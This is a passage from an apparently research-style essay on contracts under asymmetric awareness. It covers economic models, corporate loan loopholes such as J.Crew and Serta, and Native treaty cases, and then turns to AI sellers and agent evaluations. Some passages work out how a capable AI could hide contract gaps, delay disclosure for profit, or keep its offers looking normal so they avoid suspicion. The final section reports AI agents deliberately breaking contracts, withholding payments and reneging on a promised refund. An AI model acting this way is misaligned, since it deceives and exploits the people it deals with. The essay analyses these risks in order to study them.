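The first part is the human's normal share of the gains. The second is a penalty that depends only on the difference between the true expected loss, ρΔ, and the human's guess. The human does not have to identify any specific gap, or estimate probability and size correctly as separate quantities. Someone who guessed an expected loss of about 40 would be fully protected. In the example, the human guessed 0.5.

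A seller's foresight does the most harm when the buyer underestimates how much they cannot foresee. A seller without foresight would sometimes profit from this mistake by luck, but one with foresight can look for the customers and contracts where the underestimate is largest. A human buyer could err towards pessimism as a precaution, but one who is too pessimistic will insist on a price too low for any seller to accept.

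### Sellers who choose what to mention

Tirole's buyer knows that something may be missing, but other economists have modelled people who do not. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) studies an insurer who knows every possible cause of damage and a customer who knows only some of them and believes there are no others. The insurer decides which causes to mention in the policy. Mentioning a cause makes the customer aware of it, even if the policy pays nothing for it, so explicitly excluding a cause from coverage is different from not mentioning it.

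Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the insurer mentions no danger the customer hadn't already considered. The customer pays for cover against the familiar dangers and gets nothing if an unfamiliar one occurs. A clause excluding anything not listed would not help, because a customer who thinks the list is complete would think the clause excludes nothing.

Disclosure can also be a way to exploit people. In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a property worth 1,000 will suffer damage of 100 with 99% probability or 900 with 1% probability, and the customer has thought only of the 100. If the insurer keeps quiet, it can sell cover for the smaller loss at a premium of 100 and make an average profit of 1. If it announces the larger loss, the customer has no idea how likely that loss is and might take the announcement to mean that it is almost certain. A customer who put the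 probability at 99% would pay 895.96 for cover that costs the insurer 108 on average.

A more careful customer would ask why the insurer mentioned the larger loss. If that loss were 99% likely, the insurer would expect to earn only 3.96 from this policy, and could have earned 99 by keeping quiet and selling the smaller one. The customer's own beliefs therefore give the insurer no reason to mention the loss, and Filiz-Ozbay's stricter version of equilibrium rules the announcement out. But the stricter version can also rule out honest disclosure. In another example, the possible losses are 8.79 and 9 on something worth 10, and the customer knows only of the first. The customer will want the fuller policy only if they think the larger loss is fairly likely, but will believe the insurer had a good reason to mention it only if they think it is fairly unlikely. No belief meets both conditions,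 so the only policies left in equilibrium are ones that omit the larger loss.

The better-informed side sometimes has a self-interested reason to reveal a gap. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) describes a firm's owner hiring a manager. The owner knows that one of the firm's products may harm consumers and force a recall, but the manager has never considered this. Suppose the manager would take the job for 100, and the chance of a recall is 10%. The owner can promise 100 in every outcome the manager has thought of and nothing if there is a recall. The manager accepts, and the owner pays only 90 on average. If the owner can observe how hard the manager works, the owner has no reason to mention recalls.

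If the owner cannot observe a manager's effort, recalls are useful evidence of it, because careful managers have fewer recalls. Pay that depends on recalls would encourage care, but only in a manager who knows that recalls can happen. Auster shows that the owner mentions unlikely events that reveal a lot about effort and leaves out likely events that reveal little. This is bad for the manager, who would want to know about a likely event that lowers pay before taking the job. An AI that hires people for piecework would have the same reasons to mention some risks and leave out others.

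When the less aware side writes the offer, the better-informed side still chooses what to reveal. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, model a buyer who has not imagined every level of cost that a contractor might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, the contractors who have those costs will say so, because otherwise the buyer's offer would be too low for them to accept. In the simplest case, with three cost levels, contractors with lower costs are also willing to mention the high one, since it makes them look good by comparison. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them. This result seems relevant to AI suppliers, whose costs for some kinds of work may be far lower than a human customer imagines. Such a supplier would readily explain why the job might be harder than it looks, but would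 never reveal that the work might cost it almost nothing.

Unawareness also affects how much control people hand over. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study an investor who decides which projects a financial expert may choose from. The two disagree by an amount b about which project is best. In their main model, an investor who can imagine a wide range of circumstances forbids a band of projects 4b wide, to stop the expert from following his own preference. An investor who can imagine only one circumstance forbids a band just 2b wide. People who foresee less tend to delegate more, which in the language of incomplete contracts means giving away more residual control, so the expert gains more from withholding information from them. He tells investors who already know a lot everything, but tells many of the others little or nothing.

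### Is suspicion a good defence?

In many markets, buyers can protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything the seller does not mention. Sellers of good products then have a reason to prove their quality, and only sellers of bad products stay silent. Francetich and Schipper cite a result by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper that this reasoning fails when the buyer has never thought of the feature in question, because the buyer then cannot infer anything from the seller's silence about it.

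A buyer can still be suspicious of what the seller does say. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, describe a university that wants to hire a professor. The standard contract includes campus housing and is worth 1 to each side. The professor could also get 1 elsewhere. The university then offers a novel contract that appears to be worth 2 to the professor and 0 to itself, without mentioning that this contract allows it to withdraw the housing. If the professor signs, the university withdraws the housing, and the real payoffs are 0 for the professor and 2 for the university.

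A trusting professor signs, while a suspicious one refuses because the university seems to be giving up 1 for no reason. Most people are somewhere in between, because generous offers are sometimes honest mistakes. If the professor thinks that a strange offer is a trap with probability q, signing is worth 2(1 − q) on average, so the professor signs when q is 0.5 or less. Traps therefore work best where they are rare. Chen and Zhao also let the professor investigate at a cost. This raises the limit to about 0.59, because a professor who might catch a trap in time can consider riskier offers. The university sets fewer traps when losing the candidate would hurt it more.

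This defence catches only offers that look too generous. In Auster's model, the manager usually has no reason to be suspicious of the owner's contract, because it is the one an owner would have written if the manager's picture of the world had been complete. The contract gives grounds for suspicion only in special cases, such as when the owner appears to be losing money. A capable AI could check its own drafts for such signs and make sure that it always seemed to earn a normal profit, so its offers would not fail as the university's clumsy one did.

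### Giving the expert a reason to speak

If the expert benefits from staying silent about a gap because naming it gives the knowledge away, the less aware side could promise that the expert will not lose by speaking. Piermont (2023) shows in *Iterated Revelation* how this can work with an investor and a broker. There are three assets, and exchange rates are equally likely to turn out favourable or unfavourable. The investor has never thought about exchange rates.

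| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| γ | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An investor who cannot tell when exchange rates are favourable picks β, which is worth 3 on average to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would switch to α when rates were favourable and keep β otherwise. That would be worth 5 to the investor but only 1 to the broker, so the broker withholds the explanation.

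Now suppose the investor first commits to β and promises to replace it only with a contract the broker accepts, so the broker can speak without risk. On these payoffs, the best contract the broker would accept is γ when rates are favourable and β when they are not, which gives the investor 4 and the broker 3. (Piermont prints a different contract here, but it would give the investor only 2.) Both sides gain, though the investor gets less than the 5 it would have got with full knowledge.

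The broker can get still more by revealing things slowly. Suppose the investor starts out not knowing about β either, and so holds α, which is worth 2 to the investor and nothing to the broker. The broker would end up with 1 by revealing everything at once, but with 3 by mentioning β first and exchange rates later. This arrangement would reward an AI adviser for delaying disclosure as well as for what it knows.

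Piermont shows that a cautious investor can choose the best available contract at each step as if there were nothing more to learn, so the procedure doesn't require guessing what is still hidden. He also shows that the veto is necessary, in the sense that any scheme that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one of this kind. The procedure has two limits that matter for humans and AI. The investor must be able to make a binding promise to respect the veto. And the efficiency results generally fail if each side knows something that the other can't express, which is likely when a human knows her own business and the AI knows more about most other things.

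*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) deals with that two-sided case by adding a mediator. As Francetich and Schipper describe it, each party reports what it wants, the mediator tells everyone about every possibility the reports contain, and the parties revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. Payments then give everyone a reason to be truthful. The mediator's job is demanding because it requires understanding whatever the most capable party reports.

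### When the AI also writes the standard design

Tirole's design A is common knowledge, something like an industry's standard form, and the probability that it is wrong is a fact about the world. If the AI writes A, then ρ, Δ and a become things that the AI chooses. The extended example shows what it would choose if it cared only about its own profit. The seller's average is

σ(v − c − ρa) + σ(ρΔ − ρ′Δ′)

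so the AI gains from any gap that costs the human a lot, costs the AI little to repair, and does not make the human more wary. Suppose it writes a design that is certain to fail, with Δ = 80 and a = 5. A human who still guesses 0.05 and 10 pays 79.75 and loses 22.25 every time, while the AI earns 57.25. A human who expected exactly this trick would insist on a price of 40, which is well below the cost of production. The AI would recover 37.5 in the renegotiation, and each side would end up with 17.5. The human's expectations still decide the outcome, but they now have to cover the AI's intentions as well as the chance of bad luck.

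Tirole's buyer also discovers the fault after delivery, but a human may never notice that a better design existed. In the first example, there would then be no repair, so the human would end up with −7 instead of 5.5, and the AI would earn 17 instead of 29.5. This gives the AI a reason to point out the fault soon after the human signs, when it can charge for the repair. But if a gap directly saves the AI money, for instance by letting it do the work more cheaply within the letter of the contract, the AI would keep quiet for as long as the saving was worth more to it than a renegotiation.

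The basic model also has only one hidden design. Tirole allows that A′ may be wrong too, and that the shop may need a third design. His main result holds as long as finding A′ leaves the two sides equally well informed. With an AI seller, it may not, because the human could find the tax rule and get the AI to agree to fix it while the AI still knows about six other problems that the human hasn't found.

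In the models of asymmetric awareness, the insurance customer and the manager have no idea that they might be missing something. People dealing with an AI known to be far more capable will at least suspect it, so these models are too pessimistic on this point and Tirole's is more realistic. But they are too optimistic about disclosure. Filiz-Ozbay and Auster assume that a reader understands every event the contract mentions, and that the drafter can mention only events that could really happen. An AI that can draft effortlessly could list 5,000 contingencies, most of them trivial, and the human could miss the one that matters even though the contract disclosed it.

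### Would rival AI sellers expose each other's gaps?

Competition can help, because a rival can win customers by telling them what the first seller left out. Filiz-Ozbay finds that with several equally well-informed insurers, there is an equilibrium in which all of them offer full cover against every danger at no profit. It may not be the only equilibrium, but if some hidden loss is at least as bad for the customer as the familiar ones are on average, insurers reveal at least some of the hidden dangers in every symmetric equilibrium. Once competition has removed the profit from covering familiar dangers, an insurer can do better by announcing a serious new one and selling cover for it.

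Auster gets a similar result for employers who compete for a manager, but it depends on how the manager interprets offers. If the manager takes them at face value, competition leads employers to reveal everything. If the manager refuses any offer that seems to make no sense for the employer, employers can stay silent when there are few of them. Each makes a hidden profit from the events that the manager has not thought of. None can pass this profit on as higher pay, because the offer would look like a loss for the employer and the manager would refuse it. An employer that revealed the truth could win the manager outright, but with only two or three rivals, a share of the hidden profit may be worth more. So the suspicion that protects people from a single clumsy exploiter can also help a small group of careful ones keep their hidden profit. This matters for AI because only a few companies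 make the most capable systems.

The main argument against relying on competition comes from Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Their standard example is a printer whose maker says little about the price of ink. If an honest rival tells customers that the ink is expensive, they can still buy the cheap printer and get their ink elsewhere, provided they can find a close substitute. The rival has paid to educate them but gains nothing because they don't switch to its printer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

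Tirole's numbers can show when a rival seller would reveal A′. Suppose several AI sellers can all see that design A will not suit the shop, and that the human infers nothing from low prices. In the first example, they would bid the price of A down to 47.5, because the winner collects 12.5 later. Including the repair and the hold-up, the human pays 65. A rival could reveal A′ and charge up to 65 for it, against a production cost of 60, so it would gain at most 5, which is the cost of the repair that A′ makes unnecessary. If repairs were free, the rival would gain nothing. It would also gain nothing if the other sellers could see its offer and match it before the human signed, since they would compete the price of A′ down to 60. AI sellers can presumably copy each other's offers within seconds, so a rival has more reason to reveal A′ when bids are sealed.

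Tirole considers competing sellers who do not know whether the contract has a gap. In the example, they would charge 57.5, which is below the cost of production, because they hope to hold up the human later. The human gets a much better price but has as much reason as before to search for gaps. The sellers now have a reason to search too, since a seller that wins a contract with no gap loses 2.5.

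This kind of low bid is familiar from large building projects. Herweg and Schmidt (2017), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, argue that cost overruns partly reflect flaws in the original design that bidders noticed and kept to themselves. If the buyer chooses on price alone, a bidder does best to win the contract first and raise the problem once the buyer can no longer switch to another seller. In the published version, Herweg and Schmidt (2020) show that a simple two-stage auction can get all the sellers to report flaws early and still give the job to the one with the lowest cost. The buyer does not have to know in advance what the flaws might look like, so the auction is promising for a human facing several AI bidders. However, as Francetich and Schipper point out, it relies on a neutral arbitrator and on flaws that can be verified afterwards, and studies of real procurement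 find that the parties often disagree about the flaws.

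## Has the better drafter won when both sides were human?

People who found a gap in a contract before the other side did have often profited from it, as the models predict. How much they kept has depended on the exact wording, the court, and whether the loser got to write another contract. Some of the best evidence comes from corporate lending, where both sides had expert lawyers. Treaties between the United States and Native nations were much less equal, because the stronger side wrote them in its own language.

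### How J.Crew moved its trademarks

In 2014 the clothing company J.Crew renegotiated a loan of about $1.5 billion from a group of lenders. Its trademarks were part of the collateral, the assets the lenders could claim if it did not repay. Ayotte and Badawi recount in *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* that when J.Crew later ran short of money, its advisers searched the 87,000-word agreement and found a way to move about $250 million of the trademarks to where the lenders could not claim them.

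The agreement did not bind all of J.Crew's companies equally. The "loan parties" owed or guaranteed the debt. Some other subsidiaries, called restricted, gave no guarantee but still had to obey the agreement's limits on borrowing. Unrestricted subsidiaries could borrow as they liked, and the lenders lost their claim on any asset that validly passed to one. J.Crew could transfer assets to a subsidiary, which counted as an investment, only under one of the exceptions in the agreement. The section on investments had 21 of them, and J.Crew combined three:

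1. A general exception allowed investments of up to $100 million or 3.25% of total assets, whichever was greater, plus an amount that depended on earnings.
2. Another let loan parties invest up to $150 million or 4% of total assets, again with a possible addition, in restricted subsidiaries that were not loan parties.
3. Clause (t) let a restricted subsidiary of that kind make investments with no cap at all, provided it financed them with the proceeds of investments it had received under certain other clauses.

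Two law firms' accounts, Torys' *The J.Crew “trap door” and its implications* (2019) and King & Spalding's *How did they do it*, explain how these provisions worked together. J.Crew used the first two exceptions to give a restricted subsidiary, J.Crew Cayman, a 72.04% interest in its trademarks. The interest had a stated value of $250 million, the sum of the two dollar caps. J.Crew Cayman then used clause (t) to transfer the trademarks to an unrestricted subsidiary, which could pledge them again. J.Crew offered holders of its unsecured debt new notes backed by the trademarks. These investors had ranked behind the lenders but now ranked ahead of them on some of the company's best assets.

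Clause (t) was meant to let J.Crew invest overseas tax-efficiently, and nobody seems to have noticed in 2014 that it could also be used to move collateral out of lenders' reach. This was a gap in the contract even though the wording seemed to allow the transfer. The wording was not perfectly clear either, since Torys questions whether the trademarks were "proceeds" under the clause. No court decided the point. Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, report that lenders challenged several such deals, known as dropdowns, but that the disputes always settled.

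According to Locke Lord's *J.Crew Group Inc* (2017), the lenders could then expect to recover about 41 cents on the dollar. The company was already in trouble, so the transfer explains only part of that loss. The trademarks' stated value was about 16 cents for each dollar of the loan. But borrowers usually estimate the value of what they transfer, and trademarks are hard to value, so the caps limited the damage only as far as the valuation was honest. Buccola and Nini point out that a borrower could move $500 million of intellectual property through exceptions that allow only $100 million.

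### Two rulings on the same day

The mattress maker Serta Simmons used a different method, called an uptier, in June 2020. Buccola and Nini explain it with an example. Lender A has lent a company $20 million and Lender B has lent it $30 million, on equal terms. B holds 60% of the loan, so it can vote to let the company take on new debt that ranks ahead of the old. B then lends another $40 million and swaps its old loan into the new debt, so it now holds $70 million of the new debt. If the company later turns out to be worth $70 million, B gets all of it and A gets nothing. If all the debt had ranked equally, A would have recovered about $15.6 million.

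Loan agreements usually require lenders to share payments in proportion to what they are owed. Serta's agreement made an exception for the company buying back its own loans in "open market" purchases. Serta agreed privately with a bare majority of its lenders to borrow $200 million more and to swap their old loans for $875 million of new debt, and it treated the swap as an open market purchase. A bankruptcy judge accepted that interpretation in 2023.

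On 31 December 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reversed that ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Bid to Rehear Serta Debt Transaction Case* (2025), Serta broke the agreement by approaching chosen lenders privately instead of going to the secondary market, where investors trade existing loans. The excluded lenders had won the main argument, but it took them four and a half years from the deal. Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules That Serta Simmons Uptier Violated Credit Agreement* (2025) notes that the court sent their claims back to the bankruptcy court, so they still did not know what they would recover.

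That same day, in *Ocean Trails CLO VII v MLN Topco Ltd* (2024), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, ruled the other way on a similar deal by Mitel, a telecommunications company. Mitel's agreement let it "purchase" its loans "at any time" and said nothing about an open market. The excluded lenders argued that Mitel had exchanged or refinanced the loans, not purchased them. The court answered that a deal could be both, and that a buyer can pay with debt as well as cash. The agreement also required the consent of every lender "directly" harmed by certain changes, but the court held that the harm here was indirect.

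The excluded lenders also relied on the duty of good faith, which New York law implies in every contract. The judges agreed that the duty existed but refused to read it as a promise of equal treatment, because sophisticated parties had written detailed rules on when lenders would share equally and could have banned this deal. On this reasoning, the more contingencies a contract covers, the more deliberate its omissions look, which hurts the side that overlooked one. An AI that can draft thousands of clauses could benefit by leaving one out.

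The difference in wording explains much of the difference between the two results, since "open market" restricted Serta and no similar term restricted Mitel. The courts' methods of interpretation may also have mattered. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* reads the Serta ruling as a sign that some courts will interpret such permissions narrowly and consider the context. The point also remains unsettled in New York law. Selendy Gay, which represented the losing lenders in Mitel, reports in *NY Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Excluded Lenders’ Claims in STG Logistics* (2026) that a trial judge let a good-faith claim over a newer deal proceed, without ruling on its merits. The excluded lenders in that deal were still receiving interest, but allegedly only for as long as the company chose to pay it.

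### What the lenders did next

Lenders write new loans all the time, so they could block a manoeuvre in new contracts without waiting for the courts. Buccola and Nini read 664 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022 and recorded which ones blocked each manoeuvre.

| Protection in new contracts | Before the deal that exposed the gap | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks an uptier by any means | about 40% | over 85% |
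| Requires more than a bare majority to push a loan down the ranking | about 10% | about 70% |
| Allows no unrestricted subsidiaries, so no dropdown is possible | about half | about half |
| Allows them, but bars transfers of important intellectual property | none | more than half of those that allow them |

Lenders closed the gap Serta had used within about two years. They were much slower to respond to J.Crew: clauses protecting intellectual property hardly appeared for three years and spread only after several more companies had moved such assets in 2020. Half of new contracts still allowed unrestricted subsidiaries. Buccola and Nini conclude that the freedom to use these subsidiaries must be worth more to some borrowers than it costs their lenders, since the Serta episode shows that lenders can change a term quickly when they want to.

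That is plausible, because companies also use unrestricted subsidiaries to finance new lines of business. But their figures also fit the explanation that some borrowers drive harder bargains. Contracts with companies owned by private equity firms were about 29 percentage points less likely to rule out dropdowns than otherwise similar ones, though those companies may instead need more flexibility. The Serta gap was also easier to close, because it took only one more line in the list of changes that need every lender's consent, while banning unrestricted subsidiaries would have taken away something borrowers wanted.

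Each repair left other routes open. A clause about intellectual property doesn't protect a ship or a factory, and the law firm Orrick called its 2020 article on the early repairs *A “Trap Door” Intact*. Another law firm, Cahill (2025), reports that by 2025 lenders were writing restrictions against the "double dip", in which a dropdown subsidiary lends money to the main company against collateral, creating a second claim on the assets of the main company and its guarantors. Cahill adds that new loans generally still let borrowers buy back debt from selected lenders, one of the two ingredients of an uptier.

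The repairs also don't change loans already signed. Some time after the Serta deal, CreditSights' *Up-tiering Liquidity Management Transactions, Recoveries and Broader Context* found that 62% of the loans in a large index still had the gap.

### Why experienced drafters leave loopholes

Ayotte and Badawi argue that these expensive loopholes, which even well-paid lawyers keep leaving, are a by-product of the way contracts improve. Lawyers usually copy terms that have worked before, combine them and make small changes, without knowing how every term will interact with the others. Ayotte and Badawi imitate this process with a genetic algorithm, a computer method that creates new solutions by combining and altering the more successful old ones.

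In the simulation, an agent moves around a board of 100 squares looking for investments. A good one adds 10 points and a bad one subtracts 40, but the agent will take either. The contract's terms can depend on whether a square holds an investment, but not on whether that investment is good. Position is a clue to quality, however, because bad investments usually lie just east of good ones. The contract has 128 terms, one for each combination of things the agent might find in its own square and the four next to it. Each term requires the agent to move in a certain direction, requires it to move at random, or lets it choose.

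The simulation starts with 200 random contracts. After each agent has made 50 moves, higher-scoring contracts are more likely to become parents. A new contract takes its first terms from one parent and the rest from the other, and each term has a one in 1,000 chance of changing at random. This goes on for 300 generations.

Early contracts do well by keeping the agent almost still. A typical one lets it take a single good investment, then makes it walk in a small square until its time is up. Later contracts steer the agent away from bad investments, so they can let it roam. Ayotte and Badawi then introduced a flaw by changing the term for an investment with nothing beside it, so that the agent could take it. Such an investment is usually a bad one, left over after the agent has taken the good one next to it.

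| | Generation 50 | Generation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the agent visits | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Average score | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Average score with the flaw | −9.2 | −22.6 |

The later contract is much better when it works but much worse when it fails. On these figures, if both contracts are equally likely to have the flaw, the later one has the higher expected score unless that probability is above about 48%. In practice, a flaw does harm only if somebody finds it. J.Crew's advisers found one when the company was desperate, but many similar flaws have probably gone unnoticed. An AI that found every flaw would remove that protection, and a short, restrictive contract might then be the better choice.

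Real loans offer some support for this. Most contracts that blocked uptiers before 2020 did so by accident, because they had kept an older, stricter rule against borrowers buying back their loans. Nobody in the model can foresee a loophole and close it in advance, which probably makes loopholes too common in the model. Nobody drafts in their own interest either, so no loophole is deliberate. Ayotte and Badawi acknowledge both omissions, which matter for an AI.

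### Treaties written by the stronger side

Native nations that signed treaties with the United States had none of the lenders' advantages. American officials wrote the treaties in English, and a nation could not draft a better one the following year. American courts partly make up for this by reading a treaty as the Native signatories would have understood it and resolving ambiguities in their favour. *Indian Canon Originalism* (2013) traces this rule to *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), in which Chief Justice John Marshall stressed that the Cherokee signatories could neither read nor write English and had relied on an interpreter. Collins (2013) finds strong support for the rule in contract law, where courts generally interpret ambiguity against the drafter.

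The rule helped the weaker side most in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winters v. United States* (1908). In an 1888 agreement, the Gros Ventre, Assiniboine and other peoples gave up a vast area of Montana, and the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine kept the Fort Belknap Reservation as a permanent home. The Milk River formed the reservation's northern boundary, but the agreement did not specify who owned the water. Settlers upstream built dams and diverted more than 5,000 miners' inches, an old measure of flow. They argued that their land was as dry as the reservation, that Congress had opened it for farming, and that thousands of people now depended on the river. They also argued that the tribes would have had the water written into the agreement if they had wanted to keep it.

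The Court thought the silence could be read either way. But the purpose of the reservation was to let its people live by farming and raising stock, and without irrigation the land was "practically valueless". They were unlikely to have kept the land and given up the water that made it usable. The Court applied the rule in favour of the reading that preserved the agreement's purpose, and upheld an order protecting 5,000 inches of water for the reservation. It added that nobody could expect the tribes to anticipate every inference others might later draw from the text. The Court was condescending in doubting that they could have foreseen such a "double sense", but its reasoning is close to a legal remedy for asymmetric awareness.

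The stronger drafter, the United States, did not lose this case, however. It had sued on the tribes' behalf, and the loss fell on the settlers. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo Nation wanted something from the United States itself.

American soldiers had marched the Navajo some 300 miles to a barren reservation, where about 2,000 of the more than 8,000 detained died. Barrass, in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*, describes how the Navajo negotiator, Barboncito, made clear that his people expected enough water at home for crops and livestock. The 1868 treaty let them go home but did not mention water. The Nation later asked the courts to make the government assess its water needs and plan how to meet them. Barrass, who thinks the Court decided the case wrongly, cites the Nation's own figure that the average person on the Navajo reservation now lives on seven gallons of water a day.

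The Navajo Nation lost by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*, the Court accepted that the treaty had reserved the water the reservation needed, as *Winters* would suggest, but held that the government had no duty to take active steps to secure it. The treaty did list other duties, and CBS News reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion mentioned schools, a chapel, and carpenter and blacksmith shops. As in Mitel, the terms the drafters had included made it harder to argue that they had meant to include more. Kavanaugh also wrote that updating a 155-year-old treaty was not the judges' job. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, said that the majority had rejected a request the Nation never made.

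So the Court was willing to infer from silence who owned the water, but not that the United States had to find it. If a customer's contract with an AI supplier didn't mention her data, a court reasoning the same way might rule that she still owned it but refuse to make the supplier help her move it elsewhere.

### How close are these cases to a bargain with an AI?

The loan cases are closest to a contract between an AI and a company with good lawyers, but they lack the most worrying feature, which is one side having more foresight at signing. J.Crew apparently had no more foresight than its lenders in 2014 and gained its advantage by searching the contract harder later. A far more capable AI could do that search before signing and leave in a clause it could exploit without mentioning it.

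An AI could also leave less time for repairs. After J.Crew, only a few companies tried dropdowns before 2020, so lenders had time to argue and redraft. An AI that found a similar flaw in a standard form might, within days, exploit it against every customer who had signed. Lenders can survive such a loss because each usually holds a small piece of any one loan, and they can protect themselves in the next contract, but someone who has signed over her pension or her only business may not get another chance.

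Uptiers show a danger that a model with one buyer and one seller leaves out. Serta recruited a majority of its lenders to a deal that came at the minority's expense. An AI that dealt with thousands of people under one agreement could do the same if the agreement let a majority change the terms for everyone.

The treaties are closer to contracts with AI in how unequal the two sides were, but much of that inequality was military. The Navajo negotiated as captives, so their problem was one of power as well as foresight. Barboncito also thought of water and raised it, but he did not control the text. Similarly, asking an AI the right question may not help much if the answer never gets into the contract.

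Humans would start from a better position than the Native nations in one respect. The Native nations had to bring their claims to the other side's courts, but disputes with an AI's owner would, at least for now, go before human judges, who could apply a rule like the one in *Winters*.

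## Do today's AI agents keep agreements or exploit them?

AI agents told only to maximise their payoff often break their contracts. They also use loopholes in rules and instructions, though the evidence for this is thinner. There is hardly any evidence on whether they would spot a gap in a contract before signing and keep quiet about it.

Breaking a contract is different from using a gap in it. A seller who takes the money and never sends the peas has broken a written term. If the contract doesn't mention freshness, a seller who sends peas that are nearly off is using a gap.

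### A catering contract that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* introduced ContractSim, a game in which two AI agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five production weeks. The caterer makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. Payment weeks alternate with production weeks, and the game starts and ends with a payment week.

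The game has six versions, which differ in how much can go wrong and how much money is at stake. In the two riskiest, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3, an order of ten tomatoes may deliver only five, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil before every production week. Only the caterer knows these odds. The two sides have 50 rounds to reach a deal and cannot communicate or renegotiate afterward. Hold-up therefore can't occur in ContractSim. A separate experiment examined it with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

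Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in all nine possible pairings. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing could go wrong, some of their contracts were as good as any possible. In the riskiest version with low stakes, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that left both sides better off, on average, than no deal. Seven did so in the other high-risk version, and all nine in the four easier ones.

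The agents did not add clauses for handling problems unless a prompt encouraged it, though such clauses could have produced better contracts. A clause might let the caterer substitute dishes of equal value, carry a shortfall over to the next week, or accept a deduction from the next payment. It might also let one side walk away after the other's breach. When agents added such clauses after being prompted, the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or more likely to be kept.

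These omissions don't look strategic. Only the caterer knew the risks, and it had the most to gain from a clause excusing short deliveries. Yet between 11% and 31% of the caterers' proposals were infeasible, depending on the model, compared with under 4% of the customers'. In Tirole's model, the better-informed side keeps quiet because it benefits from doing so, whereas here the caterers' silence mostly hurt the caterers.

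### How often the agents broke their word

To judge what agents do after signing, the researchers programmed three benchmark players. The complier picks the plan π with the highest expected payoff among those that will almost certainly keep the contract:

maximise E[u(π)] subject to P(contract kept | π) ≥ 0.95

The exploiter picks the best response to a partner who always complies, which in this game is to contribute nothing. An exploiting caterer, for example, takes the money and cooks no food. The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it and then stops contributing.

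Each model then carried out 180 ready-made contracts in each role against these players, so its poor bargaining could not affect the results. The table covers games against the conditional complier, which never broke a contract on purpose.

| | Broke the contract first, as customer | Deliberate share of those breaches | Broke the contract first, as caterer | Deliberate share of those breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
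| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 3% | – |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It met about 83% of its obligations before any breach by the caterer, which is consistent with making five of six payments. A conditional complier acting as caterer can punish a breach only by stopping work, which does not hurt the customer once the work is finished. GPT-5.6 Sol's payoff was about $366, compared with $344 for a conditional complier in the same role.

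Some breaches were unintentional. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' written reasoning and sorted the breaches into deliberate ones, planning failures and misreadings of the contract. This sorting is preliminary, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning. As a caterer, Gemini usually failed because it ran short of ingredients or cash or did not follow its own plan, and it broke only 8 of the 180 contracts on purpose. But difficulty does not explain the overall pattern, because the agents broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

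Misreadings made up between 1% and 18% of the breaches, depending on the model and role. They are the closest these results come to disputes about gaps in a contract, so ContractSim almost entirely tests whether agents keep promises they understand.

It also shows that ending the relationship is a weak deterrent when one side has already been paid. A caterer that took the first payment and delivered nothing made about $56 against the conditional complier, while an honest caterer made $49. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that honesty paid. Against a customer that kept paying regardless, the exploiting caterer made $145. The three AI models protected themselves better than that customer did, and they nearly always stopped cooperating with an exploiter. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to stop when it played the caterer, and it lost about $20 on average.

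The prompts in these games told the agents to maximise their own payoff, so an agent that broke a contract was arguably doing as it was told. When the researchers added an instruction not to break the contract first, or incentives such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, the rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, the customers' payoffs fell towards the benchmark and the caterers' fell well below it, because much of the agents' earlier success had come from breach.

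Behaviour also changed when the game had a different story and larger sums. The researchers turned the riskiest low-stakes game into a contract for hosting AI models, keeping the rules but multiplying every sum by 1,000. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 57% of these games, compared with 32% in the catering version, averaged over both roles and all three benchmark partners. Because the story and the sums changed together, it isn't clear which mattered.

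TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending business and was told to maximise its bank balance after a year. Claude agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then withheld the refund. It finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3.

### Evidence that agents use gaps

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested more directly whether models exploit gaps. They told a model to keep as many of its possessions as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving one gold ring arguably complies, though almost anyone who asks for some rings wants more than one.

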